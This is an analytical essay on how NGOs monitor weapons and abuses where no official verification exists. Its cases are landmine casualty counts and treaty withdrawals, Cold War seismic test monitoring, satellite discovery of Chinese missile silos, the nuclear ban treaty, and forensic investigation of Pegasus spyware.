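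MAG, the clearance organisation that helped found the ICBL, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that casualties rose 10% from 2024. Compared with the previous edition's figures, that is 650 more people, and Syria accounts for 587 of them. Many Syrians went home after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and walked into old minefields. Researchers may also have found it easier to collect reports there afterwards, although it is not clear how much this added to the increase.

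The casualty total depends heavily on who can reach the victims and when. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), released in June, covered 40 countries and listed 745 casualties in Myanmar. Five months later that figure had more than doubled. The revision is larger than the worldwide increase over 2024, so a 10% change from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real change in casualties. Even the final figure for Myanmar is probably too low. Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* notes that many casualties there go unreported.

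The 2025 edition attributed mine and ordnance contamination in Ukraine to the most widespread use of anti-personnel mines in decades, yet it recorded only 293 casualties there for 2024. Researchers cannot work near the front, and armies at war have good reason to conceal their losses. The casualty figures in the series are therefore best read as minimum counts, mainly of civilians.

ABC News reports that the 2026 edition attributed new mine use to the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and to armed groups in a dozen countries, most of them in Africa. A year earlier, the editors listed 12 states outside the treaty that produced mines or had not ruled out producing them. They thought that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively making or developing mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that the new edition still places Russia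 in the active group.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. This is true of Myanmar, but much less so of Syria, where most casualties are caused by explosives left over from earlier fighting. A rising total can therefore mean that the ban is failing, that refugees are returning to contaminated land, or that more people are recording casualties.

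### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode on landing and remain dangerous, as mines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons, closely followed the landmine model, and MAG (2026) describes it as inspired by the mine ban. Norway and a group of like-minded states negotiated it outside the CCW, alongside an NGO coalition, and opened it for signature in December 2008. Russia, China and the United States also stayed out of this treaty.

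The ICBL and the Cluster Munition Coalition merged in 2011, and the same organisation now monitors both treaties. Cluster Munition Monitor has appeared every year since 2010. Cluster munition use is often easier to attribute than mine use, because a cluster attack happens at a known time and leaves rocket casings and a recognisable pattern of small craters, whereas a mine can lie in the ground for decades before anyone finds it. Up to its 2025 edition, the Monitor had recorded no use by any member since states adopted the convention. But Russia and Ukraine, which have both used the weapon heavily since 2022, had never joined, so the clean record reflects who joined more than how well the ban restrains an army under pressure.

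### When a state leaves openly

Between 2024 and 2026, five European states gave up one or both treaties. Each treaty requires six months' notice.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
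| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons freely and that Lithuania could not risk giving up any means of defence. Campaigners warned that the decision would set a precedent. Twelve days after it took effect, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty too. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, but said the country faced no immediate military threat. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

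The campaign had some good evidence for its reply, much of it from the armies concerned. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had assessed whether to leave the treaty and advised against it. Their commander said that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that minefields need watching around the clock. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no military need to withdraw. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces had written that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. Humanity & Inclusion, another founding member of the ICBL, argued in *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025) that the harm from mines far outweighs any temporary military advantage.

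In 1996, statements like these from soldiers had helped to win the ban, but this time they changed nothing. Dense Russian minefields, mostly a mix of anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, had done much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, said that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". A defence minister in Vilnius or Helsinki could reasonably conclude from this that the earlier assessments were out of date.

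The ICBL also collected more than 80,000 signatures on a petition and obtained appeals from 101 Nobel laureates and from Lloyd Axworthy, whose invitation had started the Ottawa Process. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC objected publicly. At least 22 of the 166 member states expressed concern. The Monitor's editors described the members' reaction as "relatively muted", and all five states left on schedule.

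Ukraine could not leave in this way, because under the treaty a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ends. Its draft law relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban trusting the security assurances it received in 1994 from Russia, Britain and the United States.

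Human Rights Watch and the Monitor replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and is meant for wartime. That argument seems right. Their claim that the Vienna Convention's rule does not apply during armed conflict is less convincing, because the article they cite only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to the Counter-IED Report. Ukraine has continued to use mines despite these objections.

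The treaty still binds Ukraine, so the Monitor can keep recording its violations. Naming and shaming depends on a state's promise to follow the treaty, which Finland has withdrawn. Monitors can still publish evidence that a government's reasons for leaving are weak, as they did with the army assessments, and so make leaving a little more embarrassing for the next state. They can also track what former members do. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce mines, and the CCW's weaker protocol still limits how they may lay them.

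Monitors will have less information to work with. Treaty members must report the mines they keep for training, and Finland's reports showed more than 12,000, one of the two largest such stocks among the members. Now that Finland has left the treaty, it no longer has to report that figure. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have recently joined the treaty, which now has 162 members, but none of the three borders Russia.

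### The BioWeapons Monitor

NGOs have tried to apply the model to biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and stockpiling them, but it too has no inspectorate. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Members are supposed to file yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. In the early 2010s fewer than half did so, and many of those kept their declarations from the public.

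The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of NGOs, launched the BioWeapons Monitor in 2010 with Landmine Monitor as its model. Researchers in a handful of countries, including Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, wrote profiles of their own countries, covering relevant laws, biodefence work, the most secure laboratories and any research that others could misuse. Most of the information came from scientific papers, official documents and questions to ministries. The last edition appeared in 2014.

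The immediate reason the BioWeapons Monitor stopped was probably a lack of money, since the small network behind it depended on short-term grants. Landmine Monitor had steady government donors, who also needed its figures to decide where to spend on clearance and medical care. Nobody needed the BioWeapons Monitor in that way, because there were no victims to count or cleared land to measure, and a profile that found nothing suspicious gave donors little reason to pay for another.

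Even with more funding, biological weapons would have been hard to monitor. A minefield has one purpose, and casualties reveal its presence. A laboratory that grows anthrax may be developing a vaccine, testing a detector or preparing a weapon, and it can use the same equipment for all three. The difference lies largely in the intentions of the people inside and the quantities they make, which outsiders can't see. The Soviet Union ran much of its weapons programme inside a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. AI resembles this case more than landmines, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether the model being trained there is harmless or dangerous.

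Even deaths may not establish whether a country has broken the ban on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where the army had a microbiology facility. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons, talked to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their explanation plausible. In 1992 he was able to take a team to the city. They interviewed families, worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the army facility.

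## Nuclear weapons: independent test monitoring and a treaty without the nuclear powers

Outsiders needed thirteen years to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk. An underground nuclear explosion is much easier to notice, because instruments thousands of kilometres away record the shaking it causes. In the 1980s a US environmental group helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet Union's main test site because it wanted to remove a practical objection to an agreement between the nuclear powers. Three decades later, a coalition of NGOs helped win a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The coalition bypassed the nine states that have the weapons, none of which took part, and tried to change how everyone else regards them.

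### How a seismometer identifies an explosion

A simple seismometer is a weight on a spring inside a frame. The frame moves with the ground, the weight lags behind, and the instrument records the difference.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. This produces strong P waves, which arrive first and compress the rock as sound compresses air. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into waves that shake the rock sideways or roll along the surface. An event with strong P waves and weak surface waves was probably an explosion. Depth also helps identify earthquakes, since nobody can bury a bomb fifty kilometres down.

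Small explosions are harder to detect from far away because their surface waves may be too weak to measure. Higher frequencies can help. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces two simultaneous recordings from a group of Norwegian instruments in 1979. The low-frequency recording shows only a distant earthquake, while the one at slightly higher frequencies shows a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. But high frequencies fade with distance, so the best place to listen for small tests is near the test site.

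By the 1980s the two superpowers were also arguing about size. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 they had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists estimated the yield, *q*, from the measured magnitude, *M*:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*A* and *B* are constants from tests of known size. The correction accounts for differences in rock. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs P waves, while the rock under the Kazakh site lets them through, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an identical American one. The United States had seen how large this error could be in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 a US Air Force panel accepted the need for a correction but recommended only about half of what the data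 suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for these accusations.

Random error made the accusations sound more plausible. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600, so a cheat could not have relied on the error to hide a test that size. Combining different types of wave would have reduced the error. With *Z* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*, so a factor of 2 falls to 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. However, some of the most useful waves travel badly over long distances, and the United States had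 no stations inside the Soviet Union.

### The stations near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed at a conference in Copenhagen that private groups build their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was already working on a similar plan. The NRDC was mainly a domestic organisation, better known for environmental work.

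Cochran presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Within a week Velikhov had government approval, and on 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to run three stations around each country's main test site. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987) reports that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American seismologists had the first station working at Karkaralinsk on 9 July and two more by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

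The first instruments stood on the surface. Better ones went into boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that these would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the site. That was a design target, but early data were encouraging. The rock evidently carried high frequencies well, since *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) shows a recording of a moderate seismic event 626 kilometres away with clear signals up to at least 30 vibrations per second, the limit of the filter used.

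Three stations were too few to police a test ban across the whole Soviet Union. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief technical adviser, and two colleagues had argued that this would take 25 stations inside the country and 15 elsewhere. They thought this network could detect a one-kiloton test even if the Soviets muffled it by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern.

The stations also missed the Soviet tests themselves. When testing resumed in February 1987, the government insisted on switching the stations off around each test. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and was supposed to return the day after the test, but transport was so poor that the stations were down about half the time. Cochran replied that the stations' main purpose was to show that nobody was testing in secret, and that the NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider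 had received before. This defence is reasonable if the aim is a total ban, since there would then be no legal tests to require a shutdown, but it would not reassure anyone who suspected that the host might use the shutdowns to hide tests.

The stations could still help with the dispute over the size of Soviet tests. They recorded American tests in Nevada, whose yields the US government knew, and so gave a direct measure of how much the seismic signal weakened on the way to Kazakhstan. The first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

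### On-site access and its effects

Suspicion of inspectors had held up test-ban talks since the 1950s. The project cast doubt on most Americans' assumption that Soviet secrecy was the obstacle. Soviet officials let foreigners live and work near a nuclear test site. The US government, by contrast, limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and barred them from the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that measures yield with a cable buried beside the bomb. The Reagan administration wanted the Soviets to accept CORRTEX, which cannot detect secret tests because someone has to install the cable in advance. Soviet scientists did not get to work in Nevada until 1988.

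Velikhov then arranged other visits. In 1987 a US delegation that included three members of Congress inspected a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the US government said violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar in a place the treaty forbade, though it could not manage a battle. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. In 1989 scientists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear missile, and a detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from up to 70 metres away. US negotiators had maintained that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspection.

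The stations had access only by invitation, so they provided monitoring rather than verification. They showed that a government could tolerate foreign instruments near its most secret sites if its leader wanted to.

The project had its quickest political effect in Washington. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC wrote that several moderates had seen the project as a sign of a new Soviet attitude. In the *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a congressional staffer who helped devise the measure, recalled that even supporters of a test ban had thought it had no chance of passing. He also credited the drafting, which made the US halt depend on Soviet restraint. Congress dropped the measure before it became law, and six years passed before the Senate agreed to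 stop testing.

From 1988 the partners moved the stations further from the test site, and the US government took over the funding. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990) lists the three Soviet stations that the United States would use under the protocol to the 1974 treaty. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, came from the NRDC's agreement with the Academy. An NGO's work can rarely be traced so directly into a treaty.

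The project's contribution to later test-ban talks is less clear. Amramina and Pilipenko, in their Russian history of the project, write that the demonstration restarted stalled negotiations and that scientists and NGOs achieved what politicians could not. Van der Vink and Paine think verification was never the main obstacle, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. On their account, the project could remove a respectable excuse for testing but could not change the policy. Their view fits the dates better. By the time Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed, protesters had helped to close Semipalatinsk, and Russia and France had both stopped testing. Most people who have written about the project also took part in it, including Paine, who later joined the NRDC.

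Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but nine states that must ratify it before it can take effect, including the United States, have not done so. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has nevertheless complied with it since 1998. US officials have accused Russia and China of conducting very small tests, but they have offered no evidence against Russia, and the seismic evidence about China is ambiguous. Outside scientists can contribute to such disputes because many civilian stations record the same seismic waves as the official network. In a US National Science Foundation press release (NSF 1996), van der Vink compared these stations to a "neighborhood watch".

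### Satellite images and the Chinese silo fields

The NRDC needed Soviet permission to put a seismometer in Kazakhstan, but buying a satellite photograph of a country doesn't require that country's permission. Since about 2000, companies have sold images sharp enough to show vehicles and buildings, and newer satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. Small groups of analysts now do work that only intelligence agencies could do during the Cold War.

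In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research institute, reported about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Eveleth knew that China had put large inflatable domes over silos at a missile training area, presumably to hide the work, so he looked for similar domes in images of other deserts. He found them at Yumen, about three kilometres apart in a grid, with trenches that could carry cables. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos. Researchers at a US Air Force institute then identified a third field.

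The domes, the trenches and the match with the training area made it unlikely that the sites were wind farms, as some Chinese commentators said they were. The Pentagon later reported that China had completed about 300 silos. But photographs could not show what China would put in them. In the 1970s the United States had considered moving 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an enemy would have to attack them all. Korda and Kristensen warned in 2021 that China might likewise leave many silos empty. If it did, counting each silo as a missile would overstate the threat.

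Nobody seems to have published an error rate for this kind of work, and one would be hard to calculate because governments rarely confirm what a site is for, but some individual mistakes are on record. In 2011 a Georgetown University project led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, used satellite images and Chinese sources to study China's military tunnels, and suggested that they might hold as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists put China's total at a few hundred. Critics traced the larger figure to unreliable claims that had circulated on the internet since the 1990s. The tunnels were real, but the number of warheads could not be inferred from them. In the same year, reports that a factory at Hasakah in Syria might be a uranium enrichment plant were based partly on the shape of its buildings. Independent researchers found people who knew the plant, and it turned out to be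 a textile mill.

Even accurate findings can help one government more than another. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force, publicised the Hami discovery as confirmation of its own warnings about China, and supporters of new US weapons cited the silos. The finding was more useful to the Pentagon because the analysts had not worked for it. Much of the best imagery also comes from US companies that have the US government as a major customer. For more than twenty years, US law kept those companies from selling sharp pictures of Israel, which has unacknowledged nuclear weapons. Analysts can partly correct for this by studying every nuclear power, as the Federation of American Scientists does when it publishes estimates of the American arsenal alongside the Chinese one.

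There are now too many images for people to search by eye. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) expect machine learning to help analysts notice changes at sensitive sites. Such software might have found the domes sooner, but somebody would still have had to work out what they meant.

### ICAN and the 2017 treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007 as an initiative of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups. It modelled itself on the Ottawa Process and focused on the harm nuclear weapons do to people. Governments discussed the same subject at three conferences in 2013 and 2014, hosted by Norway, Mexico and Austria.

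The campaign also needed a forum without a veto, so it used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. Xanthe Hall, who lobbied there for ICAN, describes the work in IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026). Campaigners divided the delegations among themselves, kept a spreadsheet of voting records, and waited in the lobby for diplomats who did not answer messages. The United States wrote to its NATO allies urging them to vote no rather than abstain. A delegate from a country applying to join NATO told Hall that he liked the idea but could not risk the application. Afghanistan's delegate left the room during the vote.

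The resolution passed on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The margin was too wide for lobbying in the last few days to have decided the result. ICAN's earlier work probably mattered more, but many governments had their own reasons to act. IPPNW's account describes them as fed up with living under a threat from a handful of countries. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

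The treaty bars its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It does not settle how to verify that a nuclear power has disarmed. Members can name a competent authority later, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains. The negotiators could leave this open because no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks.

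By late November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to a UN report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half of the world's states. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea remain outside the treaty. So do the 33 "umbrella" states, mostly NATO members, that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. *The status of the TPNW* (2026), from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor produced by the NGO Norwegian People's Aid, counts all 54 African states as supporters and 33 of 47 European states as opponents.

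### What a ban can do without the nuclear powers

Supporters argue that the treaty stigmatises the weapon, and that this can influence even states that never sign. Several powers outside the landmine ban, for example, stopped exporting mines. The American memo of 2016 is some evidence of this, since it warned that the treaty would undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that thought the ban meaningless would hardly have put such pressure on its allies. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor adds that ratifications have lately followed much the same path as those of the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at the same age, though at a lower level. But the comparison leaves out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all early members of the NPT.

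Evidence from investors is easier to count. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Surveys by ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX found 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. The treaty cannot explain all of this divestment, since Norway's state oil fund began excluding these companies more than ten years before the treaty existed. The effect on the companies is also doubtful, because other investors buy the shares and governments pay for the weapons. Defence shares have risen since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some European funds have relaxed their rules on weapons. Divestment shows that some institutions consider nuclear weapons disreputable, but there is little sign that it has made them harder to build.

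Governments' actions are less favourable to the supporters' case. The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and all nine nuclear powers are modernising or expanding their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Sweden voted for the ban in 2017 but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members but not to the third. When these countries felt threatened by Russia, they gave more weight to the protection of a nuclear ally than to the stigma attached to nuclear weapons.

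Unlike the landmine treaty, the ban also required very little of the states that joined. Nearly all of them had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they mainly gave up the option of relying on another state's.

NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that some opponents consider the treaty divisive and think it could weaken the NPT. In 2016 Britain, France and the United States predicted that a ban would make consensus at the next NPT review impossible. The two reviews since then have failed, but so did the 2015 review, before anyone had begun negotiating a ban, and in 2022 Russia blocked agreement over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The evidence that the ban has damaged the NPT is weak, as is the evidence that it has reduced any arsenal.

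The treaty's members can do some things without the nuclear powers. Their first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. As with the landmine treaty, members can carry out this duty whoever else stays away, and people near Semipalatinsk could benefit. But according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the members put off creating a trust fund and did not settle who would pay in the long term. The treaty does not oblige the states that carried out the tests to contribute.

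## Commercial spyware: NGOs as forensic investigators

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell to governments for secretly taking over people's phones. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can copy messages, contacts and photographs, and turn on the microphone and camera. Early versions infected a phone when its owner tapped a link in a text message. Later ones use "zero-click" attacks, which need no action from the owner. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government bodies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals.

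Human rights law already protected privacy and free expression, so NGOs could object to spying on journalists without first winning a new treaty, but they had to prove that the spying was happening. Amnesty International set up a Security Lab for this work in 2018. Access Now, a digital rights NGO, runs a helpline for activists and journalists who fear they have been hacked. Citizen Lab is part of the University of Toronto but works closely with both organisations. These investigators need permission only from the phone's owner, unlike the seismologists near Semipalatinsk, who needed an invitation from the Soviet government.

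### How investigators find spyware

Most cases start with a request for help, perhaps after an odd text message or a warning from Apple. With the owner's consent, investigators examine a backup of the phone, looking through ordinary records such as the web addresses it contacted and the programs that used its internet connection.

A single odd entry in a phone's records proves little, so investigators also check its timing and whether it matches earlier cases. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) describes the iPhone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist. On 11 February 2019 the phone contacted a suspicious web address, and about ten seconds later it ran a program called "bh". The same name appears in a copy of Pegasus that Citizen Lab obtained in 2016, after an attack on Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates. That copy also contained the word "Pegasus",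 so the shared program name connects the later infections to NSO's product.

The servers behind the attacks provide separate evidence. Many shared a distinctive configuration, and Amnesty found 201 web addresses by scanning the internet for it. It found about 500 more by looking for similar registration patterns. When an infected phone has contacted one of these addresses, investigators have a record of the attack from outside the phone as well as inside it.

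Publishing such findings helps other investigators, but it also warns the company. In August 2018 Amnesty reported that someone had targeted one of its staff with Pegasus. Much of NSO's server network shut down that month, and a redesigned one appeared in September. Around the start of 2020 NSO also changed Pegasus to delete some of its traces, but the deletion was incomplete and left gaps. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) reports that the lab's researchers had never seen these gaps on a phone without Pegasus.

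For that review, Amnesty and its partners gave Citizen Lab copies of several phones with no information about the owners. Citizen Lab confirmed infections on four of them. Of the 45 suspicious program names on Amnesty's list, 28 were also on Citizen Lab's own list, and Citizen Lab had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app. This is good evidence that the method rarely mistakes ordinary software for Pegasus, although the review gives no error rate. The two groups were not fully independent, since they had exchanged server addresses in July 2020.

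Victims can choose whether to be named in the report, and Amnesty uses code names for those at risk. When Citizen Lab finds a previously unknown flaw in a phone's software, it informs the manufacturer, which can then fix the flaw for all users, many more people than the investigators could examine.

### The Pegasus Project

In July 2021 seventeen media organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation that the French non-profit Forbidden Stories coordinated and Amnesty's Security Lab supported. It began with a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, some of which belonged to suspected criminals. Reporters identified the owners of over 1,000 of the numbers. These owners included at least 188 journalists and ten heads of state or government, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists that took part.

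Amnesty examined 67 of the phones. The table combines OCCRP's totals with a breakdown from *The NSO "Surveillance List"*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day.

| Result | iPhones | Android phones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful infection | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Signs of an attempt | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Inconclusive | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 15 | 67 |

Android phones keep fewer of the records that Amnesty needs to find an infection, so the absence of detected infections does not mean that they were safer. The success rate of 37 phones out of 67 also can't be applied to the whole list because, as Zero Day pointed out, the owners who handed over their phones may have been unusually likely targets.

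NSO denied that the list had anything to do with Pegasus. NSO's lawyers suggested, in OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, that the numbers came from a "Home Location Register" lookup service, which anyone can use to check whether a phone is connected to a network. NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, told Calcalist in *NSO CEO exclusively responds to allegations* that the company had 45 clients with around 100 targets each per year. That makes about 4,500 targets a year, or 22,500 over five years, so the list's 50,000 numbers would be far too many if each stood for a hacked phone.

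But the list could also contain numbers that clients had only considered or checked. A government planning to attack a phone would want to know whether it was switched on, and a source familiar with NSO's software told the reporters that Pegasus included such lookups. So NSO's explanation of the data may be correct and still not clear the company.

The timing is the best evidence that the list was connected with surveillance. On 27 phones, Amnesty found 84 traces of Pegasus that dated from close to the time the phone's number was added to the list. Of these, 59 appeared within 20 minutes of that time, including 15 within one minute. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain this. It is still unknown who compiled the list or how many of the other numbers led to an attack. Amnesty called the data "irrefutably linked" to potential targets, a stronger claim than the evidence supported for the list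 as a whole.

Hulio also said that NSO had investigated the 37 phones and found that no client had targeted any of them. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the company does not know whom its clients spy on. He explained that clients must give NSO access to their logs after a complaint. This check works only if a government accused of abuse provides accurate logs.

Within two weeks, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, examined the phones of two journalists at the news site Mediapart and confirmed Amnesty's findings on the infection, the method, the dates and the duration, according to Mediapart's account in NDTV. ANSSI had no part in the investigation and no reason to protect Amnesty's reputation, so its agreement counts for more than Citizen Lab's. Arfi and Salvi reported in *Phones of five French ministers found to be infected by Pegasus spyware* that official French analysts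 then found traces of Pegasus on the ministers' phones. The central finding, that governments used Pegasus against journalists and politicians, now rests on evidence from examined phones and would hold even if the list turned out to be something else.

### US trade restrictions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO and Candiru on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to export to either company, and officials refuse applications by default. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology, but it does not ban NSO from selling Pegasus.

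The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence, without naming its source, that governments had used the companies' spyware against journalists, activists, academics, officials and embassy workers. NGOs had spent five years documenting attacks on journalists and activists, and the decision came less than four months after the Pegasus Project. But the United States also had its own security to consider, and a month later Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware on State Department phones. NGO evidence helped and probably supplied most of the human rights case. Whether it was decisive depends on what US intelligence agencies already knew, which remains secret.

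NSO was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The company tried and failed to get off the list in 2025 and has lobbied in Washington since, according to press reports cited in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court filing by eleven NGOs. A group of American investors bought control of NSO in 2025, which may make US officials more receptive to it.

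### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In 2019 Meta's messaging service WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used its servers to target about 1,400 users with Pegasus. Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp identify the targets and found more than 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society among them. WhatsApp sued NSO in California that October, well before the Pegasus Project, as Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* notes. NSO argued that it worked for foreign governments and so shared their immunity from lawsuits. An appeals court rejected this argument in November 2021.

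The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ordered NSO to hand over the Pegasus source code. In December 2024 she ruled that the company had broken US computer fraud law, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp* by Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm. At the trial on damages, the firm relied on WhatsApp and Meta engineers to explain the attacks to the jury (Davis Polk, 2026). NGO evidence was therefore incidental to the verdict. No NGO had WhatsApp's server records or its power to question NSO's executives under oath.

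In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October Judge Hamilton cut this to about $4 million, nine times the compensation for WhatsApp's actual losses. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she wrote there had been too few such cases for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". Including compensation, the final judgment was $4,447,190. This is a small business expense for NSO compared with the price of its spyware. Forbidden Stories' *While France was considering buying Pegasus, Morocco was spying on its ministers* puts the price under discussion with France at 60 to 80 million euros.

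The same ruling permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business, but it was still operating a year later. The order does not cover NSO's customers or other messaging services, so it does not protect an activist whose phone those customers attack by another route. It also rests largely on the harm to WhatsApp's business, because the law NSO broke protects computer systems.

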